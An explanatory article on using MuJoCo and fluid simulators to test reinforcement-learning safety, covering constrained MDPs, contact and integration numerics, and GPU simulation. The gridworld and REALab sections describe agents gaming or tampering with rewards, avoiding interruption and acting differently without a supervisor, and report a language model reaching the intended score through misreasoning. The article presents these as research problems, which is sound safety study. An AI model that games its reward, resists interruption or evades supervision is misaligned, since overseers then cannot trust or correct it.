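# Physics simulators as test beds for reinforcement learning safety: MuJoCo and fluid simulations

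## What is being tested, and why simulators are used

A physics simulator is a program that computes how bodies or fluids move when forces act on them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, use simulators to train robots and other controllers. Some of them also use simulators to test safety, by checking whether a robot reaches its destination without running into anyone and how often it runs into someone while learning. This work uses two kinds of simulator: MuJoCo, which computes the motion of jointed bodies in contact with each other and with the ground, and fluid solvers, which compute the motion of fluids such as air and water. Earlier safety tests used a much simpler environment called a gridworld, a small board of square cells on which the learner moves one cell at a time.

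### Learning from reward, and learning under a limit

Suppose a wheeled robot has to carry parcels across a warehouse where people also work. The state at any moment includes the robot's position and speed and the positions of the shelves and people. The learning program, or agent, observes as much of the state as its sensors pick up and chooses an action, such as how hard to drive each wheel. The world then moves on by one step and the agent receives a reward, a single number that might be small for each centimetre gained towards the delivery point and large for arriving. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, which is now usually a neural network. An episode starts at the loading dock and ends at delivery or a time limit, after which everything returns to a starting position for another attempt. Early in training the robot moves more or less at random. Over many episodes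 the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

The mathematical form of this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state for any state and action, a reward function $R$, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action and not on anything earlier. That is why the robot's speed has to be part of the state: from its position alone nobody could work out where it will be a moment later. The usual score of a policy $\pi$ is its expected total reward,

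$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1, often 0.99, which makes later reward count for a little less. To solve the MDP is to find the policy with the highest $J$.

Nothing in that definition concerns safety. If the fastest route clips a worker's trolley and the reward counts only progress, the fastest route wins. The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a second number called the cost, for instance 1 for every step in which the robot touches a person or a shelf and 0 otherwise. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the expected total cost $J_C(\pi)$ by the same formula as $J(\pi)$, with the cost in place of the reward. The problem is then to

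$$\text{maximize } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit, a number that a human picks. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. This has remained the common formulation: *CSPO* (2026), a recent proposal for a training algorithm, starts from the same definition.

A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each contact with a hazard. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody can tell in advance which penalty will produce the safety they want. Suppose, for example, that training can produce only three policies: a fast one that earns 100 per episode with 40 contacts, a careful one that earns 80 with 20 contacts, and one that leaves the robot parked and earns nothing, with no contacts. The fast policy scores best if the penalty is below 1 per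 contact, and the parked one scores best if it is above 4. The careful policy scores best only between those values, and the designer would need to know the results of training to find that range. A limit of 25 contacts per episode selects the careful policy directly.

Ray and colleagues add that even a well-chosen fixed penalty does nothing to keep the agent safe during training. The CMDP only partly solves this problem, as they acknowledge. Its inequality defines which policies count as safe, but not how to stay within the limit while the agent is still learning.

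The limit also applies to an average. Nine episodes with no contacts and one with 200 average 20 contacts per episode, which is under a limit of 25. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list stricter versions, including a requirement that the total cost stay under the limit with at least a stated probability, and constraints that apply at every step. They found that most CMDP methods use the cumulative cost. So calling a policy "safe" in a CMDP normally means that it is safe on average over many episodes.

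### Specification problems and robustness problems

A CMDP specifies in advance what counts as unsafe. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) also covers cases where this has not been specified. It presents nine small environments, built at the AI company DeepMind, none larger than ten cells by ten. In most of them, the agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal cell and −1 for each step. Each environment has a reward function $R$, which the agent receives, and a performance function $R^*$, which is hidden from the agent and scores what the designers wanted. The paper calls a problem a specification problem if the two functions differ, and a robustness problem if they are identical and the difficulty lies in the conditions the agent faces. The environments cover four problems of each type.

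The specification problems are:

- Safe interruptibility: the agent should neither seek nor avoid interruption by its operators.
- Side effects: it should reach its goal without needless changes to its surroundings, above all irreversible ones.
- Absent supervisor: it should behave in the same way whether or not a supervisor is present.
- Reward gaming: it should not exploit errors in the reward function to collect more reward.

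The robustness problems are:

- Self-modification: the agent should behave well where its own actions can alter its program.
- Distributional shift: it should cope with a test environment that differs from the training environment.
- Adversaries: it should detect and adapt to both friendly and hostile intentions in its environment.
- Safe exploration: it should respect safety constraints during learning as well as afterwards.

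The side-effects grid gives a numerical example of a specification problem. A box stands between the agent and the goal. The quickest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and it can still be moved back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this grid, gives the quick route a reward of 45 and the detour 43. The hidden performance function, which measures what the designers care about, deducts 10 for a box in a corner, so the quick route scores 35 and the detour still scores 43. The quick route therefore earns the agent two more points of reward but scores eight points lower on performance, and nothing the agent receives during training reflects that loss.

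The lava grid, by contrast, tests for distributional shift. The agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and in the test the bridge has moved by one cell. Falling into the lava scores badly on both functions, so the reward is right. The agent fails because it learned a route that no longer exists.

In specification problems, the agent is graded on something it cannot observe, which could seem unfair. Leike and colleagues accept that description but defend the choice, arguing that real reward functions leave things out and that designers need agents that follow the spirit of an objective rather than its letter. They also argue that ordinary training pushes towards solving robustness problems, because a more robust agent collects more reward, whereas a faulty reward function gives the agent no incentive to correct it. They conclude that specification problems probably deserve higher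 priority in safety research.

However, the performance function measures task success as well as safety, so an agent that stands still and harms nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. A CMDP makes results easier to interpret by using a reward for the task and a separate cost for harm. But a person has to write the cost function, and can get it wrong. Ray and colleagues report the standard criticism that the constrained approach moves the specification problem from the reward to the cost instead of solving it. They reply that an algorithm can learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards, and they conjecture that a rule such as "do not strike a human" will carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling one particular product. That may well be true, but it does not help with a hazard that nobody thought of. In the warehouse, if neither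 the reward nor the cost accounts for a blocked fire exit, the robot has no incentive to leave the exit clear. A low cost in a CMDP test is therefore evidence that an agent can respect a limit that somebody has specified correctly, but much weaker evidence about the problems that Leike and colleagues ranked first.

### Why the trial and error happens in simulation

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, and on a real robot the errors can cause damage. One of the DeepMind grids represents an island, and the robot on it breaks if it enters the water. Both of the learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tried there found the way to the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. On a real island, that would have wrecked more than 100 robots. Training on a real robot would also be slow. Leike and colleagues trained each agent for a million steps and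 repeated the training 20 times, because results vary from run to run. A real robot that took ten decisions a second would need about 28 hours for one run and 23 days without a pause for all 20, even though these tasks used boards of at most 100 cells.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued that the more exploration happens in simulation, the less opportunity there is for catastrophe. They thought some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot capture many complex situations perfectly. They suggested that an agent might learn about dangers in simulation and then explore more cautiously outside it. Ray and colleagues predicted a shift towards training directly in the real world, especially where AI systems deal with people, because good simulators of people are hard to build. Three years later, Gu and colleagues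 found that most applications of reinforcement learning were still simulations, and that most of these did not consider safety.

Besides avoiding damage, simulation gives designers control that they mostly lack in a real setting, such as a warehouse with people in it. They control every quantity in the simulator and can compute a score that the agent never receives. Outside a simulator, as Leike and colleagues note, the performance function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour that the designer hopes for. Designers can also restart the same simulated episode as often as they like and change one thing at a time.

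### The case for grids and the call for physics

Researchers who test in simulation must choose how much to simulate. Leike and colleagues chose simple grids, partly to keep the learning problem simple and partly to limit confounding factors. When an agent behaves badly on a grid, the cause is more likely to be the safety problem under study than difficulty seeing or steering. They also proposed grids as a minimal check, since an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a small board is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated setting where testing is much harder. But learning on a grid was less simple than they might have hoped. They report that getting the two algorithms to maximize even the visible reward took quite a bit of tuning, because random moves are an inefficient way to explore a grid.

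Failing this minimal check is a warning sign, but an agent that passes on a grid may still fail when it has momentum or has to grip something that slips. Leike and colleagues wrote that their environments overlook all the problems that arise from the complexity of challenging tasks, and they named "3D worlds with physics" as an example of where to go next. They also warned that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove its absence, a limit that applies to any successor. They therefore wanted other techniques alongside testing, such as interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained network) and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement).

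A result in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) illustrates the warning. Çağatan and Zhao gave language models text versions of the same grids. In one grid, a tile in the corridor may halt the agent for the rest of the episode. The designers want the agent to accept that risk rather than press a button that disables the tile. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, achieved close to the best possible hidden score, as a safe agent would, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect and walked into it on purpose.

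Researchers took up the call for richer worlds within a few years. Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a set of CMDP tasks for simulated robots in MuJoCo. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), three of whom had also worked on the gridworlds, addressed specification problems. They wanted a simulated world in which the agent can tamper with its own reward, because ordinary simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent's actions cannot affect. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes their solution. The agent moves through a three-dimensional scene collecting apples, and the scene also contains pairs of blocks. The distance between the blocks in a pair encodes the reward, so the agent can change its reward by pushing a block. Moving one block corrupts the reward for the next step only, while moving the other corrupts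 it for every later step. The tomato-watering grid of 2017 had a cruder version of the same idea, a bucket cell that made every plant look watered. With blocks, tampering requires only an ordinary collision, which could happen by accident, instead of a special cell.

### What the two kinds of simulator model

MuJoCo, short for "multi-joint dynamics with contact", represents a robot as a set of mostly rigid parts connected by joints. It computes how each part accelerates from the motor forces, gravity, friction and the forces where surfaces touch, then advances all positions and velocities by one time step, typically a few thousandths of a second. A few dozen numbers are enough to describe the state of a walking robot. A fluid solver tracks the velocity and pressure of the fluid throughout a region, which it divides into many small cells or points. It updates these values by solving an approximate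 form of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. The state can contain many thousands of numbers or far more, of which the agent may observe a handful from a few sensors. The agent's actions might control small jets on the surface of a cylinder, and its reward might be a reduction in drag. The amount of computation depends heavily on the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous effects in the flow. At low values, the flow is smooth and simulating it takes fairly little computation. The flow tends to become turbulent at high values, and the solver then needs either a very fine division of space or a simplified model of the turbulence.

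Both programs approximate the real world, and a learning agent will optimize its behavior for the approximation. This raises three questions for safety research. How are these simulators useful for safety tests, and where do their computations go wrong? Compared with a test on a grid, what can a test with continuous motion, forces and flows reveal, and what does it make harder to see? Does a policy that stays within its cost limit in simulation also do so on a real robot or in a real flow?

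## How MuJoCo computes motion and contact

In *MuJoCo*, Todorov, Erez and Tassa (2012) presented the simulator as a tool for model-based control, in which a controller uses a model of the robot to predict the results of its actions. MuJoCo still describes a robot by its joints, as it did in 2012, but it no longer uses the contact method introduced in that paper. The 2012 method worked in discrete time, from one velocity to the next, whereas the current one works with forces and accelerations in continuous time. A study that cites the 2012 paper for its physics may therefore have used a different contact model from the one it describes. The current model is described in the *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's official documentation.

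### Joints, forces and the equation of motion

MuJoCo stores the state of a robot's joints. An elbow adds one degree of freedom, its angle, because a hinge permits only one kind of movement. An example scene in the documentation has 13 degrees of freedom: 3 from an arm's ball joint, 4 from the arm's four hinges, and 6 from a loose object that can move and turn in every direction. Game engines instead store the position of each part separately and add constraints that hold the joints together. MuJoCo can do this too, but its developers advise against it because it is slower and less accurate.

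The joint positions $q$ and joint velocities $v$ make up most of the state. MuJoCo finds the accelerations $\dot v$ from the equation of motion:

$$M\dot v + c = \tau + J^{\mathsf T} f.$$

- $M$ is the inertia matrix, which plays the part of mass. It depends on $q$, because an outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one.
- $c$ is the bias force: gravity, plus the Coriolis and centrifugal forces that appear when linked parts rotate.
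- $\tau$ is the applied force. It includes the motors, any springs and dampers in the joints, and a simplified estimate of drag from surrounding air or water.
- $f$ contains the constraint forces, above all the forces between touching surfaces, but also the force that stops a knee from bending past its limit.
- $J$, the Jacobian, converts joint velocities into velocities at the points of contact. Its transpose $J^{\mathsf T}$ converts forces the other way, so that the floor's push on a foot becomes a torque at the ankle, knee and hip.

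For a 2 kg box that can only move up and down, $M$ is 2 kg, $c$ is the weight of 19.6 newtons, and $J$ is 1. If the box rests on the floor, $\dot v$ and $\tau$ are zero, so $f$ must be 19.6 newtons. If a motor pulls up on the resting box with 5 newtons, $f$ drops to 14.6 newtons. In mid-air with the motor off, $f$ is zero and the box accelerates downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. Most of the difficulty lies in finding $f$. Once $f$ is known, the accelerations follow directly, since $M$ always has an inverse: $\dot v = M^{-1}(\tau + J^{\mathsf T} f - c)$.

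### One step in order

The documentation lists about 25 stages for a single time step, which come down to these:

1. Check the positions and velocities for invalid or enormous values.
2. Work out from the joint positions where every part is, and compute $M$.
3. Find out which surfaces are touching, and build $J$.
4. Compute the passive forces, such as springs and drag, then the bias force and the motor forces.
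5. Compute the accelerations that would occur if nothing were touching.
6. Solve for the constraint forces and correct the accelerations.
7. Advance the velocities and positions by one time step.

The check at the start can affect safety statistics. According to MuJoCo's documentation, the simulator automatically resets the state and raises a warning if the simulation has diverged. A researcher who ignores the warnings could log an episode in which the robot jumps back to its starting pose halfway through, and count it as accident-free.

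Each motor takes one control number and produces one force, which in the simplest case is proportional to that number. Other settings add terms for the joint's position and speed, which turns the motor into a servo that pushes towards a target angle. MuJoCo's developers acknowledge that some real motors, especially those with built-in controllers, do not fit this formula.

MuJoCo detects collisions using simple shapes attached to the robot's parts. A scene with 50 shapes has 1,225 possible pairs, so MuJoCo first discards pairs that are too far apart or belong to neighbouring parts of the same robot. It then checks the remaining pairs in detail and records a point, a direction and a distance for each contact. The distance is negative if the shapes overlap.

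The detailed check only works for convex shapes, meaning shapes without hollows. MuJoCo replaces any other mesh with its convex hull, the shape a tight wrapping would have. A mug therefore collides as if it were solid, with the gap inside the handle filled in, although it still looks hollow on screen. A video could show a robot finger passing safely through the handle while the simulator registers a collision. To avoid this, the designer has to build the mug from several convex pieces.

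### Why the contacts are soft

The traditional model treats surfaces as perfectly hard. Under a rule called complementarity, two surfaces can press on each other or move apart, but not both at once. Once friction is included, finding forces that satisfy this rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Many engines use approximate solvers, and MuJoCo's developers complain that the shortcuts in these solvers are often poorly documented.

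MuJoCo drops the strict rule and finds the forces by convex optimization, that is, by minimizing a bowl-shaped function that has a single lowest point:

$$f = \arg\min_{\lambda \in \Omega}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^{\mathsf T}(A+R)\lambda + \lambda^{\mathsf T}(a_u - a_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a candidate set of forces, and $\Omega$ is the set of forces the model permits. A contact can push but not pull, and friction has an upper limit. The matrix $A = JM^{-1}J^{\mathsf T}$ describes how strongly a force at each contact accelerates that contact and all the others. Without any contact force, the surfaces would have acceleration $a_u$. The acceleration $a_{\text{ref}}$ would push them apart in a controlled way, and $R$ sets how soft the contact is. The formula comes from Gauss's principle of least constraint, the principle that a constraint changes a system's motion as little as possible.

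The meaning is easier to see for a single body of mass $m$ with one contact. The user chooses an impedance $d$ between 0 and 1, a stiffness $k$ and a damping coefficient $b$. If the two surfaces overlap by a depth $\delta$ and approach each other at speed $u$, then $a_{\text{ref}} = bu + k\delta$. The actual acceleration is a blend,

$$a = d\,a_{\text{ref}} + (1-d)\,a_u,$$

and the contact force is whatever produces it, $f = dm(a_{\text{ref}} - a_u)$. For a box resting on the floor, $a$ and $u$ are zero and $a_u$ is $-g$, where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared. The overlap then works out as $\delta = (1-d)g/(dk)$. With illustrative values of $d = 0.95$ and $k = 2{,}500$ per second squared, the box sinks about 0.2 mm into the floor. With $d = 0.5$ it sinks nearly 4 mm. A contact becomes perfectly hard only if $R$ is zero, which MuJoCo does not allow.

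In this simple case the mass cancels out, so a light box sinks as deep as a heavy one. A researcher measuring how hard a robot is pressing should therefore use the force rather than the overlap.

MuJoCo's developers defend soft contacts by arguing that all real materials deform slightly and that designers usually make a robot's contact surfaces soft on purpose. They concede that the model has odd effects when the surfaces are meant to be hard. For instance, an object can't start to slide without also moving slightly away from the surface. They consider these effects small, which seems fair for a rubber foot on a floor. The argument is weaker for a steel peg in a steel hole, where a fraction of a millimetre determines whether the peg goes in.

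Another advantage of the optimization is that it needs few iterations. For typical robot models, the developers found that ten iterations of a standard solver gave forces practically indistinguishable from those at the exact minimum. The current default is Newton's method, which they consider better in every way. The solver still usually stops before reaching the exact minimum, so MuJoCo includes an optional check. It recomputes the forces from the resulting motion, using an exact formula, and records any mismatch.

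### How MuJoCo approximates friction

In the usual model of friction, the sideways force at a contact can be at most $\mu$ times the force pressing the surfaces together, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. A flat object with $\mu = 0.5$ starts to slip on a slope of about 27 degrees. The permitted forces form a cone when plotted in three dimensions. MuJoCo can use this cone or replace it with a four-sided pyramid, which can be faster to solve.

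The pyramid fits inside the cone and touches it only along its four edges. Halfway between two edges, the largest sideways force is $\mu/\sqrt{2}$ times the pressing force, about 29% less than the cone would allow. A foot could therefore slip under less sideways force diagonally than along the axes, which has no physical basis. MuJoCo's developers report that the pyramid and the cone usually behave very similarly, although the pyramid made fine grasping difficult in earlier releases. They consider the cone more faithful to physics.

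By default, friction at a MuJoCo contact resists only sliding. A ball on a level floor can roll forever, and an object held between two fingertips can spin freely around the line between them. The designer can turn on rolling friction to slow the ball and torsional friction to resist the spin. In a test of whether a robot leaves objects where it found them, the rolling friction setting alone could determine how far a bumped ball travels.

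### From accelerations to the next state

MuJoCo now has to turn accelerations into movement. The basic method, semi-implicit Euler, updates the velocity first and uses the new velocity to update the position:

$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,\dot v_t, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + h\,v_{t+h},$$

where $h$ is the time step. (Joints that can turn in any direction need a more involved position update.) A smaller $h$ is more accurate but takes longer to simulate. If $h$ is too large, the simulation becomes unstable. The right range depends on the model, and MuJoCo's developers call the time step perhaps the most important setting that a user can adjust.

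The choice of integration method can matter as much. The developers provide a model of a complicated pendulum whose energy should stay constant. The simulation diverges quickly under the basic method and under the one they recommend for most models. A fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which computes the accelerations four times per step, conserves the energy well, while another available method slowly loses it. Such errors matter because a learning agent can collect reward from energy that the simulation wrongly adds.

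MuJoCo also checks for collisions only once per time step. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, an object moving at 10 metres per second travels 10 cm between checks, so a small object could pass completely through a thin barrier between two checks without MuJoCo detecting the collision.

### The time step and the decision step

The agent chooses an action, and the simulator holds it for several time steps before the agent observes the result and chooses again. This interval is called the decision step.

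HalfCheetah, a standard task in the reinforcement learning library Gymnasium, shows the difference between a time step and a decision step. The robot is a two-legged runner that moves only within a vertical plane. The agent sets six torques, for the thighs, shins and feet, and the reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for large torques. According to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page, the time step is 0.01 seconds and each action lasts for 5 time steps, so the agent makes 20 decisions per second, with a decision step of 0.05 seconds. An episode has 1,000 decisions, which cover 5,000 time steps and 50 seconds of simulated time. Falling over does not end the episode early.

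At 5 metres per second, the robot covers 5 cm per time step and 25 cm between decisions. If an obstacle appeared just after a decision, the robot would travel almost 25 cm before the policy could respond. Over a full episode, it would run 250 metres.

The two intervals also affect how a researcher counts unsafe events. A foot could strike an obstacle and leave it within 0.02 seconds, or two time steps. A cost function that checks for contact only at the end of each decision step, rather than at every time step, could miss the collision.

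The length of the decision step also changes how strict a cost limit is. If every decision step with contact adds a cost of 1 and the limit is 25 per episode, HalfCheetah's timing allows 1.25 seconds of contact per episode. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends decision steps between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds, and across that range the same limit allows from 0.25 to 2.5 seconds. Cost totals from two tasks are therefore hard to compare unless both studies state their decision steps.

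### What the simulator gives a safety researcher

Besides restarting whole episodes, a researcher can save the complete state of a MuJoCo simulation at any moment and reload it later. For example, they can return repeatedly to half a second before a collision and try a different action each time, to find out when the collision became unavoidable.

This works because the standard version of MuJoCo is deterministic, so the same saved state and the same controls produce exactly the same next state. According to MuJoCo's documentation, exact repetition requires saving every component of the state, including a starting guess for the solver that has only a tiny influence, and using the same version of the program. Tiny numerical differences grow quickly once bodies collide, as they do in reality, so the same recorded actions will probably lead to a different path after an upgrade. MuJoCo went from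 version 3.5.0 to version 3.11.0 between February and July 2026, so researchers need to report the version number with any published result.

MuJoCo also computes the force at every contact, so a designer can base the cost on how hard the robot hits an object instead of whether it touches the object. To record near misses, the designer can use a setting called the gap, which makes MuJoCo list pairs of surfaces that come within a chosen distance, without applying any force between them.

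However, whether an impact exceeds a force threshold depends on the softness settings. If the 2 kg box hits the floor at 1 metre per second with $d = 0.95$, the formula for a single contact gives a force of about 209 newtons at the instant of touching when $b$ is 100 per second, and about 399 newtons when $b$ is 200. A cost that counts impacts above 300 newtons would record an unsafe event only in the second simulation, although the box and its speed are the same in both. A threshold in newtons therefore means little unless the contact settings have been matched to measurements of the real materials.

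Researchers can change the masses, friction coefficients, damping and motor strengths in a simulation. They can therefore test a policy with a heavier load or on a more slippery floor, and train it across many such variations. Since February 2026, MuJoCo has also included a toolbox for system identification, which means estimating these values from recordings of a real machine.

### What it leaves out

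MuJoCo's contact model does not track past deformation and assumes that every object regains its shape before the next contact. If a robot pushes a finger into real foam, pulls it back quickly and pushes again, the foam has not yet recovered and resists differently the second time. MuJoCo also treats a contact as one or more points, whereas a real fingertip presses over an area.

MuJoCo's equation of motion does not include wear, so a gearbox behaves the same in its thousandth simulated hour as in its first unless the designer changes the friction or adds play to the joints. Standard motors do not heat up, so a policy can apply full torque indefinitely. Designers can now add some of these effects. MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) records an optional electric motor model, introduced in April, in which electrical resistance varies with temperature. The model can also include a more detailed form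 of friction, as well as cogging, the slight jerkiness of a motor turning past its magnets. Tasks built earlier, such as HalfCheetah, which applies torques directly, do not gain these effects automatically.

MuJoCo calculates sensor readings from the exact state within the same time step, so unlike real readings, they have no noise or delay unless the designer adds it. For the runner at 5 metres per second, a delay of 0.04 seconds in a real camera would put every obstacle 20 cm closer than it appeared. A policy that clears obstacles by 10 cm in simulation could hit them on hardware because of this delay alone.

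### Simulation on graphics processors

Ordinary MuJoCo runs on a computer's main processor (CPU) and is designed to finish each step quickly. Reinforcement learning depends more on the total number of steps across many copies of the same world, which suits graphics processors (GPUs). The older GPU version, MJX, uses Google's numerical library JAX. MuJoCo Warp, developed by NVIDIA and Google DeepMind, was officially released in February 2026 (MuJoCo *Changelog*, 2026). It is also one of several solvers in Newton, a larger open-source engine by Disney Research, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, hosted by the Linux Foundation (2025). Çelebi (2026) reported the release of Newton 1.0 in March 2026.

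The published speeds come from the developers themselves. For the test version of Newton, NVIDIA's *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation* reports speeds up to 152 times those of MJX for walking tasks and 313 times for manipulation, on an RTX 4090 graphics card. For version 1.0, momo-van's *Newton 1.0 GA Release Announcement & Roadmap* gives the project's figures as 252 times for walking and 475 times for manipulation, on an RTX PRO 6000. Because the cards differ, the figures do not show how much of the increase came from better software. Both sets compare Newton with MJX, not with ordinary MuJoCo. MuJoCo's developers expect MuJoCo Warp to be slower than the CPU version for a single step of a single world.

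MuJoCo's developers claimed millions of steps per second when they introduced MJX, in release notes republished by PyUp. A researcher needs about 30,000 episodes without a failure to be 95% confident that a policy fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes. At one million time steps per second, these episodes would take about two and a half minutes on HalfCheetah, not counting the time to run the policy network. On a real robot, they would take 17 days of continuous running. Tests for rare failures are therefore among the safety tests that gain most from GPU simulation.

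MuJoCo Warp is fast on a GPU but not deterministic, because the order of some calculations varies from run to run. It also stores numbers with less precision than ordinary MuJoCo. A researcher who finds one collision in 30,000 episodes may not be able to reproduce it by rerunning the episode. Running MuJoCo Warp on a CPU restores determinism but loses the speed, and small numerical differences could still make the collision disappear. In the Newton 1.0 announcement, momo-van listed deterministic simulation as something the team was still exploring.

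MuJoCo Warp also reserves a fixed amount of memory for contacts before the simulation starts. If a pile-up produces more contacts than the researcher allowed for, the simulator's behaviour is undefined. Contact sensors have a separate limit, and MuJoCo Warp ignores any contacts beyond it. Researchers can switch off the overflow warnings to save time, but MuJoCo's developers caution that they must then check a separate record of overflows. This is a problem for safety tests because crowded collisions are the most likely to exceed the limits, and the missing contacts would make the cost too low.

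### Where other engines differ

Some engines share MuJoCo's soft formulation. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model*, for example, accepts small constraint violations in return for stability at large time steps. The older Open Dynamics Engine starts from the complementarity rule instead. A foot may slip a little earlier or later in one engine than in another, even with the same friction coefficient.

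Differences in shape and contact area matter most when a robot handles objects. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* page, users can keep MuJoCo's collision detection or replace it with Newton's, which accepts hollow shapes directly. Newton's version can also spread contact pressure over a patch of surface instead of concentrating it at points. Newton's developers expect this to help with grasping, touch sensing and transfer to real robots. Newton has separate solvers for cables, cloth, rubber and loose grains, which don't fit a model made of rigid parts.

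Two versions of MuJoCo can simulate the same stack of boxes differently. By default, MuJoCo Warp represents the contact between two boxes with at most four points. An alternative setting allows eight, which MuJoCo's developers say may make stacking more stable. If a safety test penalizes the agent for every box that falls, some of the penalty could result from this setting rather than the policy. Running the same policy in a second engine is one way to check for this.

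## How fluid simulators compute a flow, and the control tasks built on them

Water flowing past a bridge pier has no rigid parts, unlike a robot in MuJoCo, so a simulator has to compute the water's motion throughout the flow. This takes far more computation than simulating the robot, which limits which control tasks researchers can build and how thoroughly they can test the resulting policies.

### The equations of fluid motion

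The incompressible Navier–Stokes equations describe a fluid whose density stays constant. This is nearly true of water, and of air moving well below the speed of sound. Becktepe, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control*, simulate flows with these equations, which can be written as

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t} = -(\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u} + \nu\nabla^2\mathbf{u} - \nabla p + \mathbf{S}, \qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{u} = 0.$$

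Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the velocity at each point, $p$ is the pressure divided by the density, and $\nu$ is the viscosity, also divided by the density. The equation on the left is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid:

- $\partial\mathbf{u}/\partial t$ is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point.
- $-(\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u}$ is convection, the way a flow carries its own momentum along. Velocity appears twice in this term, so doubling the speed quadruples it. Turbulence comes from this term.
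- $\nu\nabla^2\mathbf{u}$ is the effect of viscosity, which evens out differences in speed between neighbouring layers.
- $-\nabla p$ is the push from high pressure towards low pressure.
- $\mathbf{S}$ stands for any outside force, such as the buoyancy of warm fluid.

The equation on the right requires that as much fluid leaves every small region as enters it. Neither equation gives the rate at which pressure changes, so the pressure must take whatever values keep inflow and outflow equal everywhere.

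For an object of width $D$ in a stream of speed $U$, the Reynolds number is $Re = UD/\nu$. It is about 100 for water moving at 1 cm per second past a rod 1 cm thick, and about 3 million for air moving at 30 metres per second past a car 1.5 metres tall. Two incompressible flows around the same shape differ only in scale if their Reynolds numbers match, so a designer can set the difficulty of a control task with this one number.

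### Cells, time steps and cost

Becktepe and colleagues built FluidGym, a set of flow-control tasks, on a solver named PICT. PICT stores a velocity and a pressure for each cell and calculates how much momentum crosses each face between neighbouring cells. It first advances the velocities in time using the existing pressure. This usually leaves inflow and outflow unequal in some cells, so PICT computes a new pressure that removes the imbalance and uses it to correct the velocities. It typically repeats these two steps once.

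The time step must suit the cell size. Fluid moving at speed $u$ through cells of width $\Delta x$ crosses $u\,\Delta t/\Delta x$ cells in a time step of $\Delta t$, a ratio called the Courant number. An explicit solver computes each new value directly from old values nearby, and its errors grow without limit if the ratio goes much above 1. PICT is an implicit solver, which finds all the new values together and can remain stable with longer steps, though it loses accuracy. FluidGym adjusts the time step to keep the ratio at 0.8 in most tasks and 0.1 in turbulent channels. With cells 1 mm wide and water moving at 2 metres per second, a ratio of 0.8 allows a time step of 0.4 milliseconds.

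Halving the cell width in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells. An explicit solver also needs twice as many time steps, so the computation increases by a factor of about 16.

Turbulence makes this worse, because its smallest eddies shrink as the Reynolds number rises. Their size relative to the object falls as $Re^{-3/4}$, by a standard estimate from Andrey Kolmogorov. Resolving them in three dimensions takes a number of cells proportional to about $Re^{9/4}$, so ten times the Reynolds number requires about 178 times the cells. The time step also has to shrink by a factor of nearly 6, so the total work rises about a thousandfold.

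For a car or an airliner, engineers avoid this cost by simulating only the larger eddies, or only the average flow, and approximating the rest with a formula. Steven Brunton of the University of Washington told *New Scientist* that the fastest computers are perhaps 100 years away from simulating the flows that matter in engineering, according to Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial encuentra una vía para diseñar alas de avión* (2026).

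Researchers check whether the cells are small enough by repeating a simulation with smaller ones and seeing whether the answer changes. Becktepe and colleagues did this for a layer of fluid heated from below, measuring how strongly the fluid carried heat upwards on grids of 5,856, 13,248 and 23,242 cells. The coarsest grid, which FluidGym uses, gave a result 2.3% higher than the finest. The measured values match the heat transfer in the easy version of the task, so the small difference is reassuring for that version. But the hard version heats the fluid ten times as strongly, by the measure used to set the difficulty, and produces finer structures on the same grid.

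FluidGym's largest turbulent channel has about 1.06 million cells. Each cell holds three velocity components and a pressure, so the state consists of more than 4 million numbers.

### MuJoCo's fluid option

MuJoCo also has settings for the density and viscosity of a surrounding fluid. It calculates drag and lift from formulas that use each body's shape and its speed through the fluid, without solving the Navier–Stokes equations. The simplest version treats every body as a box. A flat plate 20 cm square moving face-on through water meets a drag of about 20 newtons at 1 metre per second and about 80 newtons at 2 metres per second. A more detailed version treats the shapes as ellipsoids and adds lift and the extra inertia of the fluid that a moving body drags with it.

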